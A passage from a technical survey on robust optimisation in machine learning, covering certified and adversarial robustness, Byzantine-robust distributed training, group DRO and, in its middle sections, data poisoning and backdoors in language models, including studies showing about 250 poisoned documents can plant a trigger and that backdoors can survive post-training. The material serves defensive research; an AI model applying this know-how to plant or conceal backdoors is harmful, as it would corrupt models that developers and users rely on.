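
can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof for two classes considers the worst classifier with the given p_A, whose decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to the perturbation, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the input. Moving the input a distance t towards the plane lowers the probability of the winning class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ), which falls to one half when the input reaches the plane.

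Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence bound from the sampled copies. Even if the model assigns all 1,000 copies to the same class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies the limit is 1.91. Each certified prediction therefore needs thousands of runs of the model. More noise allows larger radii but also hides more of the image.

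### The best results so far

The table gives accuracy on unperturbed ("clean") images and robust accuracy, the share of images on which a model is both right and robust. The certified results from 2026 come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. The other rows, from RobustBench, are older, but those for tested robustness still lead their leaderboards.

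| Data | Permitted change | Clean | Robust | Evidence | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per coordinate | 93.7% | 73.7% | Tests | 2024 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per coordinate | 75.2% | 42.7% | Tests | 2023 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per coordinate | 44.7% | 32.2% | Proof | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Proof | 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | Proof | 2026 |
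| ImageNet | Length 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Proof | 2026 |
| ImageNet | Length 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Proof | 2026 |

The certified 81.7% is not a better result than the tested 73.7%, because the permitted changes are so different. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, whereas 36/255 is a length of only 0.14. Spread evenly, a change of that length moves each coordinate by about 0.65 of a brightness step.

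Randomised smoothing has achieved higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it to reach 71% at a radius of 0.5, though the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Progress on the main CIFAR-10 test has slowed. A large vision transformer reached 74.97% in 2025, and *Lipschitz Thinking*, from October 2026, still gives 74% as the state of the art. The 74% model trained on 300 million synthetic images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law from the same work predicts a plateau near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach, a billion times as many. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes the plateau partly to perturbed images that also fool humans.

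### The cost in accuracy and data

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of standard models. At the usual perturbation sizes, the robust models' accuracy was lower than that of standard models of the same or a similar architecture by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches were approximate. Only two robust models were more accurate than their standard counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

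How much accuracy adversarial training loses on clean images depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the table is only 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than RobustBench's standard model, but that standard model is a smaller network trained without synthetic data. The leading model is 5.8 points behind the best standard model of any kind, which reaches 99.5%.

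Adversarial training also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on new ones. Selvi and colleagues describe this as more severe than ordinary overfitting. The min-max problem protects against perturbed copies of the training examples, but a small sample may represent new images badly. Allowing larger perturbations in training does not solve this. For logistic regression, Selvi and colleagues address it by adding an ordinary Wasserstein ball around the training data, and the problem stays convex.

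More data helps too. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their networks, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, until they added synthetic images. For a network with 256 million parameters, these images raised certified accuracy at length 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. With too little data, adversarial training can even reduce robust accuracy, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, showed for a class of visible perturbations. (All of this assumes clean training data; corrupted training data are the subject of the next section.)

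### Is the trade-off inherent?

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each weakly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse their means, and the average's accuracy then falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is still right 95% of the time under this attack.

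After the adversary's change, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues used this to prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that real networks behave similarly, because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that small changes can reverse.

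Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues objected in 2020 that real images don't resemble this construction. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some coordinate, nearly seven times the usual r of 0.031. The permitted sets around them don't overlap, so some function classifies all the training images accurately and robustly. This doesn't show that a network can learn such a function from the available data, or that the function would work on new images.

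Results on the benchmark suggest that much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Between the 2017 method and the best 2024 model, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87.1% to 93.7% and robust accuracy from 44.0% to 73.7%, so the early models were far from any true limit. Some trade-off probably remains at r = 8/255, because a few of the permitted changes mislead people too. If a change makes an image show something else, a model that gives both versions the same label, as robustness requires, must be wrong about one of them.

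The choice of the uncertainty set S matters at least as much. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* claims good robustness only against the kind of perturbation used in training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* notes that leading models can fail on images that have merely been shifted or rotated. Robust optimisation guarantees nothing outside S, and nobody has specified a set that contains every harmless change to an image.

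### Language models

For text, even a rough perturbation set is hard to define. Adding just "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. Text is also discrete, so gradient ascent can't move through it in small steps. A request may have many acceptable answers, so there is often no single correct label that should stay the same under perturbation.

*Lipschitz Thinking* describes a method that certifies text classifiers within a radius measured in number of edits. The attention layers of modern language models are an obstacle to certification because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. According to the survey, no transformer is known to have certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image models.

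Most min-max training of language models therefore perturbs the vectors inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, called an embedding, and then computes further vectors, called activations, layer by layer. These vectors are continuous, so projected gradient ascent works as it does for images. In early versions from 2024, Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed embeddings, and Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed activations. Both methods made models better at refusing harmful requests and needed far less computation than training on adversarial text.

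Most perturbed embeddings correspond to no possible text, while some harmful rewordings lie far outside the perturbation ball. In 2025 Csaba Dékány and colleagues addressed this with MixAT, which combines reworded requests with perturbed embeddings. At least one attack in their collection got a harmful answer for fewer than 20% of requests, compared with more than 50% for earlier defences. These rates come from searches and not from a proof, so a stronger attack could still find more failures.

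## Can robust estimation protect a model from poisoned training data?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change the resulting model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish attacks that lower overall performance, for example by flipping labels, from backdoors. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Tests on ordinary data can therefore reveal a loss of accuracy but not a backdoor.

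Robust statistics addresses the loss of accuracy with guarantees that limit the error in an average, such as a mean or a risk, when a share ε of the data is wrong.

### Filtering gradients with SEVER

The filter algorithm estimates a mean from contaminated data. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applied it to gradients, which turned it into a defence for many kinds of training. Their method, SEVER, has four steps:

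1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the trained parameters.
3. Run one round of the filter on these gradients, and remove the examples that stand out in the direction of greatest variance.
4. Return to step 1, or stop if the filter found no abnormal variance.

Training ends where the average gradient is about zero. Poisoned examples can therefore hold the model at the wrong parameters only if their gradients cancel those of the good examples. To do this, the poisoned gradients must be large and point in similar directions, which raises the variance of the gradients overall.

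In the earlier regression example with one bad point at input 100, least squares gives a slope of 0.0055. The bad point misses this line by 0.55, less than any good point does, so trimming by loss would remove a good point. SEVER uses gradients instead, and each point's gradient is its residual times its input. The bad point's gradient is 54.7, while the largest gradient among the good points is 24.9, with the opposite sign. SEVER therefore removes the bad point, and the next fit has a slope of 1.

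SEVER's guarantee assumes that the good examples' gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, whatever the parameters, and that their average is within σ√ε of the true gradient. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then stops at parameters where the gradient of the true risk is of order σ√ε, apart from any error in the training. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For a convex loss on a bounded set of parameters, it implies that the risk is close to the lowest possible. For a neural network it implies much less, since the gradient can be small at bad parameters.

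Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a spam classifier on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features and added 1% poisoned data. The error on clean data was 3%. With the defence SEVER, it was at most 7.3% in every attack they tried, while the worst errors of simpler defences ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% poisoned data, SEVER's error reached 13.5%. The classifier initially labelled some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero. SEVER could not detect these emails until it had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error in those cases to 7.4% or less.

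On a drug-design problem with 10% outliers, SEVER had a mean squared error of 1.42. The other defences had errors of 1.51 to 2.33, and the error without added outliers was 1.23. Both experiments used convex models, and the researchers set the number of examples to remove from the known ε. They also warn that real gradients often vary a great deal in a few directions even without outliers.

### Training on unreliable machines

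Large models train on many machines at once. In the simplest arrangement, each of n machines computes a gradient on its own examples, and a server averages the gradients and updates the model. A machine is Byzantine if a fault or an attack may cause it to send anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that whoever controls one such machine can make the average equal any vector.

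Several rules replace the average. Here f is the number of bad machines, so ε = f/n.

- Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses the gradient with the smallest total.
- The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean treat each coordinate of the gradients separately.
- Centred clipping, proposed by Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues in 2021, starts from a centre v, usually the result of the previous step. It clips each difference gᵢ − v to a maximum length λ and moves v by the average of the clipped differences.

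Repeating centred clipping until the estimate v settles gives a multidimensional version of Huber's M-estimator. If the honest machines all send the same gradient and a share ε < 1/2 of the machines are bad, the bad machines can move the final v at most ελ/(1−ε) from that gradient, where λ is the clipping radius. At ε = 10%, this limit is about 0.11λ.

| Rule | Bad machines tolerated |
|---|---|
| Average | None |
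| Krum | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean | Up to the share dropped at each end, which must be below half |
| Centred clipping, repeated | Fewer than half, if the honest gradients agree |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies Krum so that it tolerates any number of Byzantine workers below half the total, which is the highest possible limit.

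Tolerating bad machines does not by itself make the result accurate. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied k machines with m examples each. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate in every direction, the trimmed mean leads to parameters with an error of order

ε/√m + 1/√(km)

No method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on the dimension. With 100 machines, 10,000 examples on each and ε = 10%, both terms are 0.001, so the bad machines roughly double the error.

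This result requires gradients whose coordinates have light tails. If the gradients have bounded covariance but not light tails, the error of the coordinate-wise rules can reach σ√(εd), according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), while the best rules achieve σ√ε. For a model with d = one billion parameters, the coordinate-wise error can be about 32,000 times larger.

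Krum's original guarantee has a different weakness. If five of 20 machines are bad, it requires the true gradient to be at least 11.6 times as long as the typical error in one machine's estimate. This condition becomes harder to meet as training approaches a minimum and the gradient shrinks.

### When honest machines disagree

These guarantees assume that the honest machines draw their examples from the same distribution. Hospitals that train a model together have different patients, so their gradients differ even when every machine works correctly.

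In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove that when up to f of n machines may be bad, the squared error of any robust rule can reach at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance among the honest machines. Suppose 100 machines each send one number, up to 10 may be bad, and the server receives 90 zeros and 10 ones. If the ones are bad, the honest machines all sent 0, so a robust rule must return 0. But if 10 of the zeros are bad instead, the honest machines sent 80 zeros and 10 ones, which have a mean of 0.111 and a variance of 0.099. The answer 0 then has a squared error of 0.012, an eighth of the variance, which matches the formula.

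Larger batches reduce this variance towards zero when the honest machines share a distribution, but some variance remains at any batch size when their distributions differ. With 40 bad machines out of 100, the lower bound rises from an eighth of the variance to twice the variance.

Individual rules can do worse than this bound. With 10 bad machines out of 100, Bareilles and colleagues put the worst-case squared error of Krum, which keeps a single gradient, between 1.2 and 6.6 times the variance. For MultiKrum, which averages the 90 gradients with the best scores, the range is 0.5 to 2.6 times. Practitioners already preferred MultiKrum, but this was the first proof that it is robust. In *SpectralKrum*'s (2025) experiments, where the machines held different data, a version of Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across attacks, lower than the coordinate-wise median.

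### Open training runs

Volunteers have trained some recent language models on their machines over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that anyone with suitable hardware could help train. It was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A validator measured how much a participant's update lowered the loss on small batches of text and used such scores to select the contributors for each round. The program then scaled the updates relative to their median length and averaged them. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier version of this scheme, used in an open training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

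Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a data centre. Open participation can therefore produce a competitive model, but this score does not measure how much damage a determined attacker could do. Scaling an update limits its length but not its direction, and a loss measured on ordinary text would probably not reveal a backdoor.

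When each machine holds only some of a model's layers, the machines pass intermediate results to one another. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules for combining gradients do not protect these results. *Agora* (2026) describes an open run that split the layers of an 8.6-billion-parameter model across 330 contributors' machines and trained it for 40 days.

Their alternative compares each result with a running average. It flags a machine whose deviation lies outside Tukey's fences, classical limits based on the quartiles of past deviations. They trained models with up to four billion parameters on up to 176 machines, assuming fewer than half were hostile at each stage. Weaker attacks escaped detection more often but also did less damage. The method needs trusted machines to do the checking, as well as an initial period without attackers.

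Checking whether machines are honest does not remove poisoned text, because an honest machine that trains on a poisoned document sends the correct gradient for that document. Poisoned documents scattered through the data therefore affect the gradients of honest machines too.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At each size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each data set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, designed to make the model produce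 gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity. A rise of 50 indicated a successful attack, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them.

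The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these contamination fractions:

| Parameters | Training tokens | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the attack needed.

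This is consistent with the theory of robust estimation, because a bound on the average error still allows large errors on rare inputs. For the largest model √ε is 0.0013, so a bound of order σ√ε allows an average error of roughly 0.0013 if σ is 1. If the trigger appears in one input in a million and raises the loss on that input by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.00001, so a model can satisfy the bound and still fail every time the trigger appears.

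The overall ε is also a poor measure of what the model learns about the trigger. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the contamination fraction among the training documents that do contain it is close to 100%. No sensible estimator can withstand more than 50%. Adding clean text lowers ε for the whole data set but not for these documents, which is a plausible reason why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

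In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. In fine-tuning, however, the number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They tested only simple behaviours and did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

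### Later work on poisoned pretraining data

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted by poisoning pretraining data survived post-training on only clean data. They tested models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the backdoors were stronger in larger models. Scores on ordinary tests hardly changed, averaging 58.5% for the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the clean one.

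Most of these runs used a contamination fraction of 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, only a weak trace of the backdoor remained, and that result comes from a single run. The backdoor behaviour was more complex than producing gibberish, so 250 documents is not a universal threshold. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment does not test whether the required number of poisoned documents stays constant as the training data grow.

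Damage to overall quality depends on the share of bad data, ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly in proportion to ε^a, where a is not a whole number and changes with model size and training time. They prove that a smooth problem would normally give a = 2, because the contamination shifts the parameters in proportion to ε and the loss near its minimum rises with the square of that shift.

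Heavy-tailed data can produce other exponents. Lowering the clipping threshold limits the poison's influence but also removes genuine extremes. In a simplified regression model where the chance of a value above t falls as t^(−q), the best threshold gives an exponent of a = 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 4 this is 1.5, which matches the earlier ε^(3/4) error for means because the loss depends on the squared error. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, the exponent is only q/(q + 2). For q = 2 that is 0.5, so halving the contamination removes only 29% of the damage. It is still a hypothesis that these results carry over to language models.

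Cleaning the data depends on recognising the poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that filtering a data set and paraphrasing its text both failed to stop one form of poisoning.

### Certificates from a vote

Another defence gives a guarantee for each prediction, including predictions on inputs with a trigger. In 2020 Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each part and combining the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so a poisoned example can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

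If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the prediction withstands any k changes to the data as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

because each change can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. Suppose 100 models give 60 votes to one answer, 31 to a second and 9 to a third. The lead is 29, so the prediction is safe against 14 poisoned examples. No assumption about the poison is necessary.

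Generated text is harder to certify because a change to one token affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend the method to sequences of tokens. They also calculate how many examples an attacker must change to force a particular harmful output, which is often more than it takes to change the output at all. In the example, 15 changes can make the second answer win, but it takes 26 to make the third win.

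In one setting, Ghitu and Wicker certified a model's choice of software tools against changes to as much as 0.5% of the data. In practical tests, voting reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. The certificates cover only the data used in post-training, not a backdoor already present in the pretrained model that all the voting models share.

Using the method for pretraining would require a great deal of computation. A certificate against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models, all of which must run for every prediction. If 260 billion tokens were divided equally among them, each would get about 519 million, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. That is 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model in the pretraining study. Ghitu and Wicker reduce the computation needed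 to run the models by fine-tuning only part of each one, but this weakens the guarantee.

The certificate also limits what the models can learn from rare sources. If no set of 250 documents can change an answer, 250 accurate documents about a little-known disease cannot correct a wrong answer about it.

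## Does optimising for the worst group help the people a model serves badly?

A model with an average accuracy of 95% may be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the data. Group DRO is a form of DRO aimed at this problem. It divides the training data into known groups and minimises the largest of their average losses:

min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ(θ, z)]

where P_g is the distribution of group g. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The adversary can change how common each group is, but not what its members are like. (A later section covers groups of annotators with different preferences.)

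### Why the groups are necessary

The divergence balls described earlier need no groups, because the adversary reweights examples one by one. In classification, this freedom can remove the benefit of robust training. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved that when the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the ball also has the lowest ordinary error.

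All wrong predictions have the same loss, so the worst-case loss depends only on p, the overall share of predictions that are wrong. For the chi-squared ball with δ = 0.1, the worst-case loss is p + 0.447√(p(1−p)), which rises with p. Suppose classifier A is wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the population and right about everyone else, while classifier B is wrong about 10% of every group. The worst-case loss is about 0.15 for A and 0.23 for B, so minimising it favours A.

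| Error | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |
| Worst case, reweighting examples | 14.7% | 23.4% |
| Worst case, reweighting groups | 14.7% | 10% |
| Worst group | 100% | 10% |

A has the lower worst-case loss when the adversary can reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. If the adversary must give every member of a group the same weight, it can't put extra weight on B's errors alone, and B has the lower worst-case loss.

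The theorem requires a worst-case error below 100%. If the radius is large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on errors, DRO can no longer distinguish between classifiers. For the smoother losses also used in training, such as the logistic loss, Hu and colleagues proved that some DRO solution makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution if φ is differentiable, the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known. With a finite sample and a limited model, DRO can differ from ERM. In binary classification, however, any stationary point of DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, and the steeper loss mainly makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers.

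Hu and colleagues tested linear models on a letter-recognition data set, using the classes as groups. When an adversary could reweight the classes, the error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for DRO without groups and 22.5% for DRO with groups. Ordinary error was higher for DRO with groups, at 19.3%, than for ERM, at 14.3%. On satellite images, DRO with groups did no better than ERM in the worst case.

### One update by hand

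Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the usual training algorithm. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η a chosen rate, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Move θ against the example's gradient, multiplying the step size by the group's new weight.

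Suppose 90% of examples belong to a majority and have the value 0, while 10% belong to a minority and have the value 1. The model predicts the same number θ for every example and is scored by squared loss. ERM gives θ = 0.1, where the majority's loss is 0.01 and the minority's is 0.81.

Suppose the algorithm starts at θ = 0.1 with equal weights, η = 1 and a step size of 0.1 for θ. If it draws the minority, it multiplies that group's weight by e^0.81 = 2.25, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then makes it 0.69. The gradient is −1.8, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.69 × 1.8 = 0.12, to 0.22. If it draws the majority instead, the weights hardly change and θ falls only to 0.09.

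The group DRO solution is θ = 0.5, where both losses are 0.25. The minority's loss falls, but the average loss over everyone rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

Group DRO can't distinguish a neglected group from one that is hard for any model. If random variation adds 0.5 to the minority's loss whatever θ is, the solution moves from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.75. This lowers the minority's loss from 0.75 to 0.56 but raises the majority's from 0.25 to 0.56.

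### Why a large network gained little at first

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three data sets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In CelebA, hair colour is correlated with gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" suggest a contradiction. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group in new data.

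| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong ℓ₂ penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong ℓ₂ penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. Once every training loss is close to zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both close to their minimum, so group DRO can improve almost nothing. Almost all the errors are on new examples. This explains the results for CelebA and MultiNLI, but not the 17-point gain on Waterbirds.

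A penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, or stopping training early, prevents the network from fitting every training example. The objective then determines which examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM got 35.7% of the worst group's training examples right and group DRO got 97.5%.

Those settings put ERM at a disadvantage. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4% on the three data sets, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

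### Simpler methods catch up

In the example with one number θ, giving both groups equal weight also leads to 0.5, without any adversary. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of this idea. One samples every group equally often, and the other discards data until every group is the size of the smallest.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
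|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding data | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

ERM did far better here than in the earlier experiments, so much of the original gap probably came from tuning. With MultiNLI excluded, discarding data averages 82.2% and group DRO averages 81.3%. Each pass through the reduced data also takes about an eighth of the time.

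MultiNLI is the exception, where group DRO does better than both discarding examples and equal sampling. Discarding keeps only about 4% of the training data, but equal sampling keeps all of it and does hardly better, so lost data can't be the whole explanation. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that group DRO does better because the misleading words affect only a small proportion of the examples.

Group labels mattered most for choosing settings. Without them in the validation data, average worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO and 10.4 points for the method that discards data.

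Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined what a network learns from ordinary training (ERM). Their network scored 73.8% on the worst group of a version of Waterbirds. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

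They therefore kept the rest of the network and trained a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data, had published figures of 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%.

Success on these benchmarks carries over only partly to groups of patients in medicine. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining a model's last layer can help the worst group in medical data, but that the model remains susceptible to misleading clues. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets, including chest X-rays and clinical notes. They considered misleading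 clues, rare attributes, rare classes and attributes missing from the training data, and the algorithms improved results for the worst group under only some of these conditions. They also found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower worst-case precision, which for patients would mean more false alarms.

Group DRO has not disappeared. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* still uses a version with early stopping (2025) as a strong baseline.

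### When nobody knows the groups

If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the CVaR at level α is an upper bound on every group's loss, because focusing on one group multiplies an example's weight by at most 1/α. For classification error, however, the bound is the overall error divided by α, capped at 100%, so for a given α it again depends only on the overall error. Zhai and colleagues found that with smoother losses, outliers can make training unstable.

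Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, uses a model's early mistakes to find neglected groups. It trains one model briefly with ERM, then trains a second on data in which the examples the first one misclassified are repeated several times. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over the four data sets, compared with 73.5% for ERM and 76.2% for sampling every class equally often.

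Even these figures depend on group labels in the validation data. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class is a partial substitute for those labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the same measure when group labels are missing. Worst-class accuracy can't detect a neglected group whose errors are spread evenly over the classes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tries to find the groups, but still measures success by predefined groups.

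### Choosing training text for language models

In 2023 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used group DRO to decide how much of a language model's training text should come from each source, such as web pages, Wikipedia or code. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so their method, DoReMi, subtracts the loss of a small reference model before comparing sources. It trains a 280-million-parameter model with group DRO, averages the weight given to each source over the run, and uses those averages as the training mixture for a larger model.

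With this mixture, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 2.6 times fewer steps to match the baseline's accuracy on a set of tasks. Its predictions improved for every source, even those given less weight. Protecting the worst source would normally worsen predictions for the others, so the benefit seems to come more from efficient learning than from that protection.

Later comparisons were less favourable to DoReMi. In 2024 Mayee Chen and colleagues found that none of the mixing methods they tested, including DoReMi, consistently beat sampling equally from every source. RegMix, from the same year, trains many tiny models on random mixtures and uses regression to predict the best mixture. It matched or beat DoReMi with about a tenth of the computation and without a worst-case objective.

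### Reasoning problems grouped by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to reinforcement learning on maths problems. Its baseline, GRPO, samples four attempts at each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the average for that problem.

The groups are ten bands of difficulty, based on pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is right. Problems change bands as the model improves. Two algorithms use the bands, each in a separate experiment:

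- Prompt-GDRO keeps a running average of each band's loss and multiplies the updates from that band by a weight that grows exponentially with it.
- Rollout-GDRO gives some bands more attempts per problem than others, while keeping the average at four. In theory, the number that minimises noise is proportional to the square root of a band's variance. For two equally common bands with variances of 1 and 9, that means two and six attempts, which lowers the average noise variance from 1.25 to 1.

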